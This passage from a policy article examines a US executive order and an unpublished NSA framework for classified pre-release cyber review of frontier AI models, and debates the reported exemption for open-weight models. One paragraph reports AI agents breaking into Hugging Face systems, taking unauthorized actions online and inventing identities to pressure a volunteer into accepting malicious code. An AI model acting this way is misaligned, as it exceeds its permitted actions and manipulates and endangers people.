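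3. The developer gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The government has to protect the developer's secrets in the meantime.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners, who use the model to find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the partners get the model, and the public may not get it until some time later. A developer that followed every step could therefore wait much longer than a month before a general release.

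Section 3(c) rules out using this process to create a mandatory license or any other requirement for government approval. It mentions publication and distribution as well as development, so it covers posting weights online. But it limits only what officials can do under that section of the order. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export law to impose a license requirement on two of Anthropic's models.

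Levi and colleagues note that the order has no penalty for companies that stay out, but think such companies could still be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners. These incentives matter more to a company that sells AI to agencies than to one that gives weights away.

Lawyers and policy researchers have found other weaknesses. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that officials need to share test results with developers only "as appropriate" and have no deadline for responding to developers. A developer also has little means of challenging a decision based on secret evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges who meets it. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, and that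 NIST publish criteria for trusted partners.

The NSA's role also takes the decision away from CAISI, the Commerce Department office with the most public experience of testing models. Insurance Journal observed in *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) that Commerce was already running its voluntary program when Trump signed the order. CAISI has published at least some of its findings, but the NSA is unlikely to publish results from a classified benchmark.

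### The unpublished framework

The order refers to "AI models" and does not distinguish open from closed ones. The reported exemption comes from the framework that officials wrote to carry out the order.

On August 3 a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials went through it with companies the next day. Almost everything known about its contents comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

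The most detailed account is Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relies on several people briefed on the meetings. According to them, a covered frontier model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, though the framework does not clearly define either of the last two conditions. During the review, the developer would restrict its employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and log who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit nearly finished versions. The framework does not cover open models, and one clause provides that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release.

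Dahlkamp and colleagues heard about the exemption from three people. It is very probably real, because several outlets reported it within a day of each other and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross publicly praised open models on the day of the meeting. But the outlets may have spoken to some of the same people, and a summary given from memory can leave out important qualifications in the text.

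It is unclear what the companies accepted. Fortune (2026) reported that those at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, while Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted that the White House announced no agreements. Both reports can be true if the agreement was informal. Later that month, the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

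Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that Nvidia, which publishes open models, had staff at the meetings. Most smaller and open-source companies did not get to see the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a September letter in which more than 25 groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish it. They argued that secrecy helps the largest companies because everyone else must work without knowing the rules. In *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026), Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute accepted that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but saw none for hiding how the program works.

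Publication would help developers of open models in particular, because the reported definition is awkward to apply to them. Every model's weights are private before release, so officials can treat a model as open only because its developer plans to publish them, and that plan may change. A company might also sell API access for two months before publishing the weights, the kind of staged release that NIST's draft guidance recommended. It is not publicly known whether such a model would be exempt from the start or covered until its weights were published.

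### Could open models come in later?

Reports that the exemption might not last appeared almost at once. Officials told companies on August 4 that they were considering adding open models, according to Mitchell's sources. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a story by the Chinese news agency Xinhua that draws on the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that exempt models might face review if their abilities later improved sharply. On August 13, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a *WIRED* report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they matched the best closed ones.

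These accounts are consistent, although what they describe ranges from a possibility to a plan. No official appears to have confirmed any of them on the record. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10, and the White House does not appear to have announced a change by early December. The exemption therefore seems to stand, but officials could have revised the framework without telling the public.

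They would not need a new executive order to do it, because the existing one already covers all AI models. The clause protecting released models would not prevent it either, because the review takes place before release.

The wording of the new condition would matter a good deal. If a model has to be "state-of-the-art" to qualify, and open models always trail closed ones by a few months, no open model will ever qualify, even one as good at hacking as the closed model that first alarmed officials. A fixed threshold would avoid this problem, because an open model would qualify once it reached a set level of hacking ability, however far ahead the best closed models were by then. The June order can be read as requiring such a threshold, since it refers to a level on a benchmark and not to a model's rank.

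### The argument over the exemption

Supporters of the exemption point out that the best closed models are better at hacking than any open one, so officials who test the closed models see each new ability first and can prepare for open models without reviewing them. The worst incidents of the summer also involved closed models. In July, OpenAI models being tested with loosened safeguards broke into part of Hugging Face's systems, and Hugging Face later counted 17,600 hacking actions over about four days, according to Mitchell. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models took unauthorized actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. In one run, an agent invented online identities to press a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but he refused, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

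Defenders also need open models, as Hugging Face did during the July attack. When a security team runs its own copy of a model, no provider can refuse its requests because they look like hacking.

A review that only American developers would agree to could also put them at a competitive disadvantage by delaying them while Chinese developers published freely. In July 2026, 32 companies and groups issued a joint statement urging the government to support open models. In August, Cairncross told a security conference that the administration wanted American open-source AI to be the world's preferred choice, and that conventional regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours. The competitive concern is fair for a long or compulsory review but weaker for a voluntary one of 30 days at most, especially as few open models would be good enough at hacking to need it.

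The main objection to the exemption is that a company can't reverse an open release, so it makes little sense to test only closed models, which can still be withdrawn. Users can also strip an open model's safeguards, which makes it more important to measure the model's underlying ability before release.

Critics add that the gap between open and closed models is small. In July, AISI, the British institute, estimated that open models lag by four to seven months in hacking ability. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Andrew Strait, an AISI official, had put the lag at five to seven months in June. The Decoder reported the institute's warning that defenders have less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

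AISI based the estimate on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, so it is weaker evidence against the exemption than it first appears. The exemption is for American open models, which are generally further behind. No voluntary American program would have covered the two Chinese models anyway. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, as saying the framework was never the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen.

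Axios reports that officials have considered other tools for Chinese models, including a 2025 proposal for an executive order that would have let American companies host them only if the companies guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any resulting breach. The order would not have affected a criminal with a private copy.

The exemption probably makes little practical difference for now. It will matter more if American companies start to produce the best open models, as the administration wants.

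### One model, a few months late

In a hypothetical case, a closed American model called Maple passes the NSA's threshold. Its developer gives the government access on January 1 and trusted partners access on January 31, then releases the model to the public on March 1. Rowan, an open-weight model from another American company, reaches the same level of hacking ability. If Rowan is released four to seven months after Maple's public release, it comes out between July 1 and October 1.

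The supporters' argument works well up to this point. Trusted partners have had five to eight months to use Maple to find flaws, and everyone else has had four to seven. A large bank can fix many flaws in that time, and the clearinghouse can share the fixes. But a rural hospital may still be running equipment that nobody has updated for years, and four months may not be enough to replace it.

Once Rowan is released, anyone can use it to attack that hospital without a company watching. Officials know roughly what to expect because Maple was tested, but two models with the same score may be good at finding different flaws. Because Rowan is exempt from testing, the first people to learn which flaws it finds could be those who download it to attack someone.

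If Rowan went through the review, officials could look for those flaws and send fixes to the clearinghouse. A review that delayed the release by the full 30 days would lengthen the shortest lag by about a quarter and the longest by about a seventh. Officials could also ask the developer to offer the model through an API first or to give defenders early access. The developer could refuse, because section 3(c) leaves the decision to the company.

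The review's usefulness depends on which models people can already download. If a Chinese company published an equally capable model in June, attackers would gain little from Rowan, and holding it back for a month would mainly hurt its developer. If Rowan would be the first open model above the threshold, the exemption is hard to defend. To save one company a month at most, the government would have skipped testing a model that nobody could recall, even though it tested one that its developer could switch off. The plan that *WIRED* reported would deal with this case, as long as officials used a fixed threshold.

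The case may soon become real. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos Preview model because it could find and exploit unknown software flaws. If open models trail by four to seven months, one could match it between August and November 2026. But the lag could be longer for the most complex attacks, and Kimi K3 was still well behind the best American models in July. The NSA's threshold is secret, so the public cannot know whether any open model has passed it.
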